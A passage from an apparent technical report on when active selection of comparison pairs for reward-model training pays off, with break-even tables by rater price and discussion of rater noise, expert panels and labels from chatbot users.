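If the design saves 25% of the labels, roughly as in the pretraining simulation, it breaks even when the random labels would have cost $24,000. If it saves 70%, as Dope did on the HH data, it breaks even at about $8,600. The next table converts these amounts into numbers of labels. The expert price assumes $300 an hour and ten minutes per comparison.

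| Rater | Price per label | Break-even with 25% saved | Break-even with 70% saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI judge | $0.01 | 2,400,000 labels | 860,000 labels |
| Crowdworker | $1.30 | 18,500 labels | 6,600 labels |
| More expensive rater | $10 | 2,400 labels | 860 labels |
| Expert | $50 | 480 labels | 170 labels |

Computing time is a minor cost when people supply the labels. If each of the 625 training steps in Oh and colleagues' experiments needed its own round of active selection, the extra time would be about 30 hours, or $120 on a GPU that costs $4 an hour. Saving 93 labels at $1.30 each would pay for that, but if an AI judge supplied labels at a cent each, the method would have to save 12,000. Their method saved no labels, so it would not have been worthwhile at either price.

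Harder comparisons can cancel the savings. If a design would need 25% fewer labels than random selection but makes raters 10% noisier, it needs about 21% more labels than planned, because the information from a comparison between nearly tied responses falls with the square of the noise. The net saving is then only 9%, and the break-even budget rises from $24,000 to about $65,000. If raters were 20% noisier, the design would need more labels than random selection.

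Selecting pairs during training costs more per label because the planner has to generate extra responses. If each response costs half a cent, generating 16 instead of two adds seven cents per label. To break even, the method then has to save about 5% of the labels if each label costs $1.30, but 78% if each costs a cent.

### Expert panels and large pools of users

Suppose a developer wants physicians to make 1,000 comparisons of medical answers at $50 each. A design that needs a quarter fewer comparisons saves $12,500 and costs $6,000. It also saves about 42 hours of the physicians' time, which could shorten the project if they are hard to book. The case for using a design is stronger if the important differences between answers are rare, such as a missing warning about a drug interaction, because random pairs might include only a few of them.

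With a very small panel, it may be better to spend the savings on more experts than on more labels. Suppose five physicians each judge 200 similar pairs, and the errors in any two labels by the same physician have a correlation of 0.02. Cutting the total from 1,000 labels to 750 raises the variance of the average by only 7%, because most of the variance comes from differences between the physicians, which a design can't remove. Dividing the original 1,000 labels among ten physicians instead of five would reduce the variance by 40%.

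*Users as Annotators* (2025) considers preferences from ordinary chatbot users, who see two responses and click the one they prefer. These labels cost almost nothing, but nobody checks their quality, so the paper proposes a statistical model that infers from users' choices how attentive they are.

In such a pool, filtering the users may be more valuable than choosing the pairs. If 40% of users click at random, a label on a near tie provides 36% as much information as one from an attentive user. Identifying and discarding the random clicks would give 67% more information from the same data, compared with 33% more from a design that saves a quarter of the labels. The developer also can't choose what users ask, and writing unusual responses for them could make the product worse. Random pairs are the sensible default here, unless the pool rarely includes a difference that the reward model needs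 to learn.
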